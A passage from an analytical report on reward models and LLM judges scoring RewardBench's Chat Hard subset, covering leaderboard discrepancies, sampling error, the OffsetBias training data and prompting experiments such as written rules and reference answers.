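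Models with nearly equal totals can have different strengths. GPT-4 Turbo won six fewer pairs than ArmoRM overall and 20 fewer on Neighbor, but it won ten more on the other adversarial parts combined and four more on Natural. Someone who needs a judge that resists deliberately misleading answers, such as those in GPTOut, has reason to prefer GPT-4 Turbo despite its lower total.

For the Skywork models, Liu and colleagues report only a score for the whole section. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 91.4%, or 417 wins in 456 pairs. Even if it won all 137 ordinary pairs, it must have won at least 280 of the 319 adversarial ones, or 88%. ArmoRM won only 71% of the adversarial pairs, so most of the rise in late 2024 came from those pairs too.

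A leaderboard can show when and where scores rose, but the models it lists differ in several ways at once. The Skywork models differ from ArmoRM in their base language model, their preference data and how they produce a score (Skywork's models use the ordinary Bradley–Terry method). We cannot tell from the scores how much each difference mattered, or whether the higher-scoring model was more sensitive to the details of the instruction.

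### Scores below chance

Of the 81 models that Lambert and colleagues tested, 35 scored below 50% on Chat Hard. A model that guessed on all 456 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard error of 2.3 points. Twenty-five of the models scored more than two standard errors below 50%, too many for chance to explain.

A model with firm preferences can still score near 50% on Chat Hard. Starling-RM-7B scored 45.8% overall, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, but it ranked 109 of the 137 ordinary pairs correctly (80%) and only 100 of the 319 adversarial ones (31%). As with the larger Starling model, a bias towards fluent answers would explain the difference.

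The lowest score, the OpenAssistant model's 22.8%, is harder to interpret. The model chose correctly in all 37 MT-Bench pairs and wrongly in all 93 GPTOut and Manual pairs, which a strong bias could explain. But in RewardBench's code pairs, which each contain a correct program and a nearly identical one with a bug, it chose correctly in all 164 Python pairs and only one of 164 C++ pairs. A preference for a certain style of answer would hardly produce such a split between versions of the same tasks, but a fault in how the evaluation handled this model could. Its score is therefore weak evidence about biases in reward models. Beaver-7B's 28.7% is better evidence because its results vary more plausibly from part to part.

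Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a chat model from Alibaba with half a billion parameters, was not built to judge answers, yet it scored 62.9% on Chat Hard, ahead of Starling-RM-34B. Unlike Starling, it did better on the adversarial pairs, getting 66% of them right but only 55% of the ordinary ones. On the easy Chat section, it scored 35.5%, compared with Starling's 96.9%.

In one set of 100 pairs in the Chat section, the chosen answers come from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat preferred Alpaca's answer in 91 of them. The same preference would raise its score on the Neighbor pairs, where a small LLaMA model originally wrote the chosen answers, and Neighbor was Qwen's best part, at 75.4%. A preference for short answers would also raise scores on Chat Hard and lower them on Chat, since the chosen answer is usually the shorter one in Chat Hard and the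 longer one in Chat.

The preference may come from the reference model that RewardBench needs to score models trained with DPO. Lambert and colleagues rescored several models without one, including three larger Qwen 1.5 chat models. The 7-billion-parameter version went from 53.6% to 89.4% on Chat and from 69.1% to 39.2% on Chat Hard, and the other two shifted in the same way. Without the reference, all three did well on easy pairs and poorly on adversarial ones, as ordinary models do. Alibaba did not document which reference model it had used in training, so the evaluation may have used a different one.

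The Qwen scores do not rise steadily with model size, although one might expect an ability to compare answers with instructions to do so. From smallest to largest, the family's standard chat models score 62.9%, 60.3%, 62.7%, 69.1%, 70.2% and 66.0%. The half-billion-parameter model is only three points below the 72-billion-parameter one. The small model's score is best explained by a preference that happens to suit the subset.

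### Different scores for the same model

Reported scores for GPT-4o differ partly because they come from different versions of the model. The May 2024 version scored 70.4% and the August 2024 version scored 76.1%. A third reported score, 79.2%, matches neither version and remains unexplained.

Lambert and colleagues list Gemini 1.5 Pro twice in one table under the same version number, with Chat Hard scores of 80.6% and 63.5%. The higher score agrees with their results for the six parts of Chat Hard, and they use it in their full ranking. The row with the lower score also has a Reasoning score about seven points lower, but almost the same scores for Chat and Safety. It could be a different Gemini model under the wrong name, or a run with another prompt. For now, 80.6% is the better-supported figure, but the model doesn't appear in the main table above because the discrepancy is unexplained.

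The same paper also reports two scores for some reward models. Starling-RM-7B has 45.8% in a short table and 45.6% in the full one, a difference of one pair. UltraRM-13b has 58.6% and 55.5%, a difference of 14 pairs spread over five of the six parts. An ordinary reward model should give the same answer the same score every time, so the 14-pair gap probably comes from a change in the software, the settings or the model file. That gap is also larger than many of those between neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

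Researchers can introduce errors when they copy scores from earlier papers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives DeepSeek-BTRM an overall score of 81.7 and a related model, DeepSeek-PairRM, 87.1. But the section scores average 87.1 in BTRM's row and 81.7 in PairRM's, so someone swapped either the totals or the section scores. This has little effect on the Chat Hard record, because the two rows' Chat Hard scores are close, at 86.2% and 86.8%. In the same table, two judges have identical scores in all four sections but different totals, so at least one of them has section scores that aren't its own.

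Four of the papers in this record report a Chat Hard score of 76.8% for ArmoRM, but the two from 2026 took their comparison scores from earlier publications, so they don't independently confirm it. ArmoRM's overall score is reported as 89.0, 90.4 or 90.8. The lowest includes Prior Sets, and the other two differ because of a revised Safety score. Comparing overall scores from different dates without checking for such changes would slightly misstate the rise.

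### When the leaders drew level

The differences between the leading models' scores were within sampling error from the start. In June 2024, ArmoRM was 1.3 points ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, but the standard error of that difference was about 2.8 points if the two results are treated as independent. The test was still useful, because both models got more than 100 pairs wrong, which left ample room for a better model to stand out. A test is saturated only when the leading scores are close both to each other and to the highest score that the labels allow.

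Skywork's larger model first scored 91.4%, which was 4.4 points, or slightly more than two standard errors, above Nemotron's score. After retraining, it scored 89.9%, only seven pairs ahead of Skywork's smaller model and 13 ahead of Nemotron, and neither lead is clearly more than chance. By October 2024, the best reward models were therefore statistically indistinguishable, at around 87% to 91%. The audit of RewardBench's labels suggests that a perfect judge might score only 90% to 95%, in which case these models were close to the limit. If the limit is nearer 97%, they still had room to improve.

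Small changes in training made about as much difference as the choice between leading models. Liu and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter model on the same data with eight different loss functions. Four versions scored between 91.4% and 91.8%, a difference of about two pairs, and the lowest of the other four scored 87.3%. A developer could gain a place or two on the leaderboard by training several versions and submitting the best, without finding a better method.

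The top of the leaderboard also became less varied. By mid-2025 it listed 166 reward models, and according to the 2025 Skywork paper by Liu and colleagues, 16 of the top 20 had the same base model or very similar training data. Liu and colleagues conclude that open reward models had stagnated since September 2024. They had an interest in saying so because they were introducing a new model, but the best overall score had risen only from 93.8 to 95.1 in that time, which supports their conclusion. Because so many of the top models are similar, their agreement on a pair is weak evidence that the label is right.

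A later model would need to score about 95% on Chat Hard to be clearly better than one that scored 91.4%. Skywork-Reward-V2 may have reached that in July 2025, so although the leading models at the time clearly converged in October 2024, measurable progress may have continued after that.

Researchers were still reporting Chat Hard scores in 2026. *Reason Only When Needed* (April 2026), a paper on LLM judges that write out their reasoning only when they are uncertain, includes them alongside results from two newer benchmarks. *Beyond Rubrics* (June 2026) reports them alongside RewardBench 2 results. The Bayesian reward model of February 2026 has the best Chat Hard score in its own paper's comparison, 89.7% against 88.4% for Skywork's retrained model of the same size. The lead is six pairs, which is less than one standard error. The general models in that comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5,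 date from 2024, so it doesn't show how general models from 2026 would score.

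## Experiments on training data

An experiment that adds one kind of training pair and changes nothing else can show more about what raised the scores than a comparison of leaderboard models. In July 2024, researchers at NC Research, part of the South Korean games company NCSoft, ran such an experiment with pairs much like those in LLMBar.

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) blamed the failures of LLM judges largely on their training data. They argued that GPT-4 wrote many of the preferred answers in most existing preference datasets, and that judges therefore learned to favour GPT-4's long, detailed style. To counter this, they built a dataset in which the answer with the attractive style is wrong.

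### Building the OffsetBias pairs

Park and colleagues took instructions from four public collections, including Alpaca, which LLMBar also drew on. They made 3,062 pairs by adapting the method behind LLMBar's GPTInst subset. As in GPTInst, GPT-4 altered each instruction, but here it also answered the altered version, and that answer became the rejected one. The chosen answer came from GPT-3.5 or from the source collection.

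In one pair, the instruction is to name ten things people can do to conserve energy. The chosen answer is a bare list of ten short items. GPT-4 changed the request to ten ways for households to use less water. Its answer opens with "Certainly!" and explains every item. A model could reject this answer because it is about water, or because it is long and chatty.

For the other 5,442 pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus answered the original instruction with an intentional error, such as a false fact or an omission. One answer about opening an online store includes the false claim that the owner needs a physical shop first. The models were prompted to write answers that looked correct without being helpful. Zeng and colleagues had used similar prompts for GPTOut.

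The researchers then discarded every pair that both GPT-3.5 and a judge trained on ordinary preference data got right. This filter and the removal of faulty pairs cut about 60% of the material, leaving 8,504 pairs. GPT-4 wrote the rejected answer in 88% of them. Park and colleagues also deliberately made the rejected answer the longer one in most pairs. OffsetBias therefore shares several features with LLMBar's adversarial pairs besides the mismatch between answer and instruction. In both, the stronger model usually wrote the rejected answer, the rejected answer is often the longer one, and a filter based on OpenAI's models removed the easy cases.

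### Adding the pairs to a reward model

Park and colleagues wanted to improve FsfairX-LLaMA3, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. Training it further on new pairs could have undone some of its earlier training, so they trained a second reward model and merged the two. The second model started from Llama 3 8B and was trained on the OffsetBias pairs plus about 71,500 pairs from FsfairX's training data.

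Merging combines the parameters of two models with the same architecture. Park and colleagues used spherical linear interpolation, which treats a block of parameters from each model as a vector. If $\Omega$ is the angle between the vectors $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the merged block is

$$\theta = \frac{\sin((1-t)\,\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\,\theta_A + \frac{\sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\,\theta_B$$

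They set $t$ to 0.5, which gives both models equal weight. When the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, the result is close to a plain average.

The merged model scored 80.7% on Chat Hard, up from 65.1%, a gain of 71 pairs. Reasoning rose from 86.4% to 90.6% and Safety from 87.8% to 89.0%. Chat fell from 99.4% to 97.2%, a loss of eight pairs. NC Research's *Model Card for Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B* also gives 80.7% for Chat Hard, but Liu and colleagues list 81.8% for the same model, a difference of five pairs.

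The small loss on Chat rules out the possibility that the reward model simply preferred short answers or strongly penalized GPT-4's prose, since such a model would have done badly there. A moderate penalty for length or polish could still have helped on Chat Hard. The answers in most Chat pairs differ so much in quality that such a penalty would rarely change which one scores higher, but many Chat Hard pairs are close enough that it could.

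The experiment also doesn't control for merging. Averaging two reward models can improve accuracy by itself, and Park and colleagues don't report a merge in which the second model was trained without OffsetBias. Some of the 15.6-point gain may therefore have come from the merge.

### What the off-topic pairs contributed

In a better-controlled experiment on an LLM judge, Park and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 268,000 items of ordinary preference data and another on the same data plus OffsetBias. Both copies trained mostly with LLMBar's instructions for judges, so the wording of the prompt cannot explain the difference between them.

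| LLMBar part | Before training | Ordinary data | Ordinary data and OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 75.0% | 81.5% | 86.5% |
| Neighbor | 32.1% | 64.2% | 81.0% |
| GPTInst | 44.0% | 73.4% | 91.8% |
| GPTOut | 55.3% | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| Manual | 47.8% | 57.6% | 71.7% |

Ordinary data alone doubled the judge's accuracy on Neighbor and raised its accuracy on GPTInst by 29 points, although nobody had built that data to resemble LLMBar. Adding OffsetBias, which copied GPTInst's method, raised accuracy on GPTInst by another 18 points and on Neighbor by nearly as much. The Neighbor pairs were written without GPT-4, so the judge had learned something that applied beyond GPT-4's way of altering an instruction.

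More surprisingly, accuracy on GPTOut rose by only one point, even though nearly two-thirds of the OffsetBias pairs resemble this part, with GPT-4 writing most of the subtly bad answers. This suggests that copying a construction method is not enough to raise the score on the matching part of the test by much.

Park and colleagues also trained versions without the off-topic pairs and without the erroneous ones. Weighting their results for the judge without OffsetBias by the size of each part gives a baseline for comparison:

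| Added to the ordinary data | LLMBar | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.1% | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Erroneous pairs only | 67.2% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| Off-topic pairs only | 77.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |
| Both | 81.4% | 88.7% | 80.5% |

HHH is a set of 221 pairs about helpful, honest and harmless answers, and the MT-Bench column measures agreement with human and GPT-4 preferences between chatbots' answers. Removing the off-topic pairs from the full mix lowered the LLMBar score by 14 points and each of the other two scores by less than half a point. The erroneous pairs alone did not raise the LLMBar score, but they accounted for nearly all of the improvement on HHH and MT-Bench, although the HHH differences are small for a test of 221 pairs.

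Park and colleagues attribute the drop on LLMBar to the similarity between their off-topic method and GPTInst. They seem to concede that the judge had fitted to the benchmark, but the flat results on the other two tests are weak evidence for this. The MT-Bench answers came from chatbots replying to the question they were given, so few would be off-topic. Even a judge with a real ability to spot answers to the wrong question would have little use for it there.

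### Side effects on a test of biases

Park and colleagues also built EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 pairs that tests for six biases. They collected the pairs partly from existing test sets and partly by hand, after studying judges' mistakes on LLMBar and other benchmarks, so the set is not fully independent of LLMBar. Except in the pairs that test for length bias, they kept the longer answer to at most twice the length of the shorter one.

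The reward model's accuracy on this test rose from 71.3% to 77.5%, or from 57 of the 80 pairs to 62. On the 17 length-bias pairs, in which the wrong answer is much longer, the number correct rose from 7 to 14. On the other 63, it fell from 50 to 48. The whole net gain therefore came from the length-bias pairs, as one would expect if the model had mainly learned to stop rewarding length.

The largest fall was in "familiar knowledge", from 91.7% to 58.3%. These pairs test whether a model prefers a well-known fact or idiom to an answer that fits the instruction. The off-topic pairs should teach a similar skill, so the fall is evidence against the idea that the reward model had learned to read instructions more carefully. But this part has only 12 pairs, of which the model got 11 right before and 7 after. Even if four pairs changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, a split that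 one-sided, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in eight.

The LLM judge did better than the reward model. After training on OffsetBias, it improved on all six biases, including familiar knowledge, and its accuracy on the pairs with controlled length rose from 63% to 85%. From the same data, the judge may have learned to compare answers with instructions, while the reward model may have learned mostly to discount length. The two models were also trained differently, and only the judge had a written criterion.

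### From OffsetBias to Skywork

Two months after OffsetBias came out, its pairs were part of the training data for the best reward models on RewardBench. Liu and colleagues included all 8,504 in the mix for Skywork's first models:

| Source | Pairs | Share | Who decided which answer was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (synthetic prompts and answers) | 59,539 | 73% | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
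| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People |
| WildGuardMix (safety) | 6,709 | 8% | People |
| **Total** | **81,973** | | |

The last column follows Liu and colleagues' description, which is simplified for OffsetBias. Park and colleagues made each pair with one answer intended to be worse, and used GPT-4 only to check the result.

Liu and colleagues trained the same two base models on three mixes. The first had about 700,000 pairs from older public datasets and did not include OffsetBias. The second had about 378,000 pairs from the sources in the table, before filtering. The third was the final mix.

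| Training mix | OffsetBias share | Chat Hard, 8B model | Chat Hard, 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 older pairs | 0% | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| 378,000 unfiltered pairs | about 2% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| 80,000 filtered pairs | 10% | 87.3% | 91.4% |

Changing the mix raised Chat Hard by 16 to 17 points before any filtering, about as much as OffsetBias had added to FsfairX. Chat fell by about three points in both models. But the new mix also added HelpSteer2, Magpie and the safety data, and none of the three comparisons isolates the effect of OffsetBias, so its share of the gain is unknown. OffsetBias could have mattered even at 2% of the mix, since adding 8,504 pairs to 268,000 items was enough to change Park and colleagues' judge.

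### NVIDIA's objection

In October 2024, an NVIDIA model overtook Skywork's on the overall leaderboard, 94.1 to 93.8, but scored lower on Chat Hard, 85.7% to 91.4%. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe how they trained the model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on human judgments only. Three to five people compared the two answers to each prompt and gave reasons for their choice. The researchers dropped pairs on which these people disagreed too much or had no clear preference, which left 6,766 pairs for training. They combined these with earlier human ratings of the same answers.

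To explain that deficit, Wang and colleagues compared the two models on each part of the subset. Their percentages convert into these numbers of wins:

| Part | Pairs | NVIDIA | Skywork | Skywork's lead | What GPT-4 supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | 95 | 96 | 1 | |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | 119 | 120 | 1 | |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | 35 | 36 | 1 | |
| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | 80 | 90 | 10 | Altered instructions |
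| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | 34 | 43 | 9 | Rejected answers |
| MT-Bench Hard | 37 | 28 | 32 | 4 | Ratings |
| **All of Chat Hard** | **456** | **391** | **417** | **26** | |

Skywork led by 26 pairs, 23 of which came from the three parts in which GPT-4 had a role. Wang and colleagues describe GPT-4's judgments as the "ground truth" in those parts and suggest that Skywork's model had learned to predict them, possibly from OffsetBias. NVIDIA's model card, *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, calls OffsetBias a likely contributor.

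The pattern is real, but the explanation doesn't fit LLMBar. Zeng and colleagues examined every pair in GPTInst and GPTOut themselves, so the labels are not GPT-4's verdicts. Copying GPT-4's verdicts would not produce Skywork's scores either, because GPT-4 Turbo scored about 17 points lower as a judge on both parts. Only the MT-Bench labels come from GPT-4's ratings, and a lead of four on those 37 pairs is within sampling error.

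It is more plausible that Skywork's model had become familiar with the kind of wrong answer that GPT-4 helps to produce. Its leads on GPTInst and GPTOut are each more than two standard errors, and OffsetBias contains both kinds of pair. The evidence is weaker for GPTOut, because OffsetBias barely helped Park and colleagues' judge on that subset. Something else in Skywork's data or base model may explain its lead there, such as the overlap between its training prompts and the test.

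The training data listed on NVIDIA's model card also shows that data from GPT-4 was neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. ArmoRM, which trained partly on GPT-4's output, scored about ten points lower on Chat Hard than Nemotron-4-340B, which trained without it. NVIDIA promotes its own data as free of restrictive licences, so it has a reason to stress the drawbacks of data that carries them.

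### A missing skill or a learned signature

Pairs like those in OffsetBias arguably filled a real gap. In ordinary preference data, both answers respond to the prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM*, a Google DeepMind paper on reward model training, that a model can then learn to pick winners without using the prompt. That strategy stops working once some attractive answers respond to the wrong question, and the model has to compare each answer with its prompt. On this view, Chat Hard scores rose because developers began to train for a skill they had neglected, and the resemblance between training pairs and test pairs is no cause for suspicion, since both target that skill.

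The opposing argument is that the resemblance extends to features unrelated to the skill, such as the length and polish of the rejected answers. A reward model that learned to mark down long, polished answers would score higher on LLMBar, but this would be useless or harmful in ordinary use, where the polished answer is usually better. Park and colleagues acknowledge some of this risk. They describe OffsetBias as a collection of counterexamples that introduces the opposite bias, and advise against training on it alone.

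### Results that bear on the choice

One way to separate the two explanations is to remove the difference between the writers. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), a Meta paper, came close to doing this. The researchers took about 20,000 real user requests that called for reasoning and had one model, Mixtral 8x22B, write both answers. It answered the original request, then made up a related request and answered that one. The researchers trained Llama 3 70B Instruct to judge such pairs by writing out its reasoning, and kept only judgments that reached the right verdict. They repeated the process five times, using the improved judge to produce new training examples.

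Accuracy on Chat Hard rose from 58.9% to 84.2%, or about 115 more pairs judged correctly. A preference for the weaker writer cannot explain the gain, because Mixtral wrote both answers in each training pair, and GPT-4 had no part in making the data. The rejected answers could still carry some other trace of how Mixtral produced them. Agreement with human preferences improved less. Accuracy on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, and agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, about the same as GPT-4's 79.1%.

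After a single round of training, reasoning requests raised the judge's Chat Hard score to 70.6%, while coding requests treated in the same way left it at 55.9%, slightly below the starting point. This result is hard to square with either explanation, because a general habit of checking answers against requests, or of spotting traces of the construction method, should have carried over from code to conversation. What the judge learned seems to have depended on the type of request.

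Human-labelled data provides a cleaner test because its pairs weren't made by answering the wrong question. When Wang and colleagues at Meta trained the same judge on HelpSteer2 for four rounds, it scored 77.2% on Chat Hard, compared with 80.3% after four rounds on the synthetic pairs. The difference of 14 pairs is within sampling error. NVIDIA's reward model reached 85.7% using only human judgments. In another NVIDIA experiment, giving an LLM judge up to three human explanations for each preference instead of one raised its Chat Hard score from 71.7% to 82.2% and hardly changed its scores on the other sections. A large gain confined to Chat Hard therefore doesn't have to come from training data built the same way as the test.

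These results make it unlikely that most of the rise from the 60s to the mid-80s came from models learning a signature, but they give less reason to rule this out for the last few points. A model that was better at rejecting answers to the wrong question should lead on both Neighbor and GPTInst. Skywork's model leads NVIDIA's by ten pairs on GPTInst but by only one on Neighbor, even though Neighbor is larger and both models got at least 14 of its pairs wrong.

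*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), also from NVIDIA, reports a later comparison that supports the same conclusion. One base model was trained on several datasets and tested on two newer benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. With Skywork's data, it scored 73.6% on RM-Bench and 64.9% on JudgeBench. With NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference, which has less than a tenth as many pairs, it scored 77.3% and 68.6%. The gap on RM-Bench's chat questions was more than seven points. Whatever gave Skywork its lead on Chat Hard did not give its data an advantage on either benchmark. However, neither benchmark focuses on answers to the wrong question, so both could have missed a real but narrow skill at spotting them.

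Training a reward model on Skywork's mix without OffsetBias would show how much of the 91.4% score depended on those pairs. A second experiment could reverse the writers in OffsetBias, so that GPT-4 answers the real instruction and a weaker model answers the altered one. Most of the gain on Chat Hard should remain if the reward model had learned to compare answers with instructions, but the gain should disappear if it had learned to distrust polished prose.

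## Experiments that state the criterion to the judge

An LLM judge takes written instructions, so researchers can change its criterion without retraining it. If the same model judges the same pairs more accurately when given a rule, new training data can't explain the gain, and memorised test items can't easily explain it, because the model's parameters are identical in both runs. Ordinary reward models hold most of the top scores on Chat Hard but normally receive no written rule, so nearly all of this evidence comes from LLM judges.

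### Telling the judge to put the instruction first

Zeng and colleagues ran such experiments on LLMBar in 2023. In their plain prompt, they asked the judge only which answer was better for the instruction. In a second version, they added three rules. The first was to consider whether an answer carries out the instruction precisely before considering its helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. The second was that an answer should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for. The third was to be objective and ignore the order of the answers.

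With these rules, GPT-4's accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 73.1% to 80.8%. Those figures weight the four adversarial parts equally. When every pair counts equally, as in RewardBench, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.0%, a gain of about 32 pairs. All but three of those pairs came from Neighbor and GPTInst. GPT-4 could apparently already recognise many answers to the wrong instruction, but gave more weight to something else by default.

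The second rule also favours short answers, which are usually the chosen ones in Chat Hard. Zeng and colleagues tested the three rules together, so the gain could come partly from a hint about length.

They also tried several additions to the rules:

- **Reasoning aloud:** the judge writes a short explanation before its verdict.
- **Swapping:** the judge reasons about the pair in both orders. If the verdicts conflict, it reads both explanations and decides.
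- **Debate:** several copies of the model, each with a different role, discuss the pair.
- **Own metrics:** the model sees only the instruction and writes up to three questions that a good answer should satisfy. For a request for three health tips, GPT-4's first question was whether the answer gave exactly three.
- **Reference answer:** the model answers the instruction itself, then judges the pair with its own answer in view.

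| Prompt for GPT-4 | Accuracy on adversarial pairs | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.1% | 89.0% |
| Rules | 80.8% | 91.0% |
| Rules and reasoning aloud | 76.6% | 87.6% |
| Rules and swapping | 80.1% | 96.0% |
| Rules and debate | 78.9% | 83.0% |
| Rules and own metrics | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| Rules and reference answer | 82.6% | 88.0% |
| Rules, own metrics and reference answer | 82.8% | 88.2% |

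The differences between the last three rows are too small to rank them with only 319 pairs. The reference answer may also have biased the judge towards short answers, because the prompt for writing it called for a concise response.

Every judge saw each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and its accuracy is the average of the two runs. A judge that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50%. Falcon-180B-Chat came close to this. When it wrote out its reasoning, it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 12% of pairs, so its accuracy of about 50% reveals little about its judgment. GPT-4 was much more consistent. Swapping made its verdicts more consistent still but no more accurate, which suggests that in most of its remaining errors it preferred the wrong answer in either order.

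The rules also helped when GPT-4 rated each answer separately. Its accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.8%, so the gain doesn't depend on how the judge handles the order of the answers.

### Judges that could not use the rule

Other models from 2023 gained less:

| Judge | Plain | Rules | Rules and reasoning aloud | Rules, own metrics and reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1% | 80.8% | 76.6% | 82.8% |
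| PaLM 2 | 60.7% | 65.2% | 55.1% | 69.5% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 47.6% | 51.4% | 50.4% | 51.3% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 32.6% | 37.1% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| ChatGPT | 32.0% | 30.6% | 33.2% | 38.9% |

Because of the filter, ChatGPT had many errors to correct, but giving it the rules corrected almost none of them. It still preferred the more attractive answer in most pairs.

A model trained to use written criteria can have the same difficulty. Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model that rates answers against a rubric, scored 47.7% on the adversarial pairs when given a rubric about following the instruction honestly, and 59.7% when also given a reference answer from GPT-4. It seems to have needed help working out what a correct answer would look like, as well as the rubric.

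### Why reasoning aloud did not help

GPT-4 scored four points lower when it explained itself before giving a verdict. Zeng and colleagues observed that the explanations often favoured the superficially better answer more strongly, and that the verdict then agreed with the explanation.

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested newer models on Chat Hard itself in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). They asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to rate the answers separately, rate them together or name the better one. It did better in every setting when it gave no explanation. For example, its accuracy at naming the better answer was 79.1% without an explanation and 76.4% with one.

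They found a second reason why explanations can make judgments worse. A judge that rates answers from 1 to 9 gives some probability to each score. Suppose it gives answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and answer B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6, which preserves a slight preference for A. After writing an explanation, GPT-4o put nearly all the probability on one score, which removed most of that information. When it rated each answer separately and the scores were averaged this way, it reached 79.8% without an explanation and 75.2% with one.

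Smaller models had mixed results. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 52.3% to 48.1% when it named the better answer without explaining, but both scores are close to chance. All of these explanations were brief and came from models not trained to reason at length before judging, so the finding may not apply to judges with such training.

The same GPT-4o model scored between 69.0% and 79.8% on Chat Hard, depending on how it was asked to judge the responses. That range is wide enough to explain the 79.2% score that matched neither of its leaderboard scores.

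### A reference answer in place of a rule

*RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same 79.2% baseline for GPT-4o. In its method, the model first revises one of the two answers, picked at random, using the other as guidance. It then judges the original pair with the revised text as a reference. GPT-4o's Chat Hard score rose to 83.6%, a gain of 20 pairs. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 60.1% to 65.1%, a gain of 23 pairs, although the row with the higher score is labelled "gpt-4o", apparently by mistake.

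The results for GPT-4 Turbo are unusable. Its scores with and without the method are identical to two decimal places in all four sections of RewardBench. On LLMBar, the method changed about 17% of a GPT-4 judge's verdicts, so the identical scores are almost certainly a copying error.

RevisEval's revision prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and doesn't give priority to instruction-following. The gain therefore probably comes from having a concrete answer to compare with. For example, an answer about "bigger fish to fry" is easier to recognize as wrong beside a correct answer about "smaller fish".

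Revision may not be necessary for this kind of pair. On LLMBar, Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 72.6% without a reference, 79.0% with a revised answer as the reference, and 79.9% with its own direct answer as the reference. A majority vote over three plain judgments reached 74.9%, so extra computation explains only part of the gain.

### Judges that write their own principles

DeepSeek's researchers tested written principles directly on Chat Hard. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, describe DeepSeek-GRM, which reads a prompt and its answers, writes principles for judging them, criticises each answer and gives it a score. Before building it, they tried principles on existing models, and later they exchanged principles between models:

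| Principles in use | GPT-4o | Gemma 2 27B | DeepSeek-GRM 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 59.1% | – |
| The judge's own | 75.9% | 64.0% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o's, filtered | 77.8% | 68.0% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM's | 78.1% | – | – |

The filtered principles had an unfair advantage because they carried information about the labels. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers four times, and the researchers kept the principles that led to the answer labelled as better. A principle favouring brevity, for example, would be kept mainly for pairs where the shorter answer had that label. Even so, the filtered principles helped GPT-4o judge only eight more pairs correctly.

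Gemma's improvement with its own principles is cleaner evidence because it involved no labels. Gemma judged 22 more pairs correctly, which suggests that a weaker judge can benefit from working out a standard first. GPT-4o did not improve with the same step. DeepSeek-GRM's principles raised its score by two points, which is within sampling error.

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek also tested their model without the principle-writing step. Its overall RewardBench score fell from 86.0 to 82.0, but they don't break this result down by section, so the effect on Chat Hard is unknown. They do report that training without mathematics preference data lowered the Chat Hard score from 78.3% to 70.4%. Familiarity with LLMBar's methods of construction is unlikely to explain this drop, because mathematics pairs have little in common with those methods. Training on mathematics may have taught the model to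 value correctness over fluency.

However, a written principle was not necessary for a high score. DeepSeek-BTRM, an ordinary reward model with the same base model as DeepSeek-GRM and much of the same data, scored 86.2%. DeepSeek-GRM came close, at 85.7%, only when it judged each pair eight times and a second model chose which judgments to count.

The model in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) writes a more detailed standard. It classifies each prompt as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning prompt, it solves the problem itself. For a chat prompt, it writes a rubric, gives each item a weight, justifies its choices and compares the answers item by item. The best version averaged 91.4 across RewardBench, but its Chat Hard score can't be worked out from that average.

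A model may write a rubric and then not judge by it. During reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues rewarded RM-R1 only for reaching the labelled verdict, whether or not that verdict followed from the rubric. RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM also see both answers before they write their standards, so either could choose an answer first and then write a standard that favours it. GPT-4 could not do this in the LLMBar experiments, because it wrote its metrics from the instruction alone.

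### Judges that take any written principle

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) present an 8-billion-parameter judge of the same name that takes its standard from the user. They tested how much its verdicts depend on that standard using the hard part of RM-Bench, where a correct, concise answer competes with an incorrect, detailed one. The model scored 82.5% when the standard was correctness alone, and notably lower when the standard gave length and correctness equal weight.

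One of the principles Yu and colleagues tested reversed the standard by asking for long answers and telling the judge to ignore accuracy. A model that followed it should disagree with most of the labels, since the longer answer in these pairs is usually the wrong one. They chart the result but don't discuss it. They do discuss the principles that put correctness first, but the model could satisfy those partly by preferring correct answers regardless of the principle it was given.

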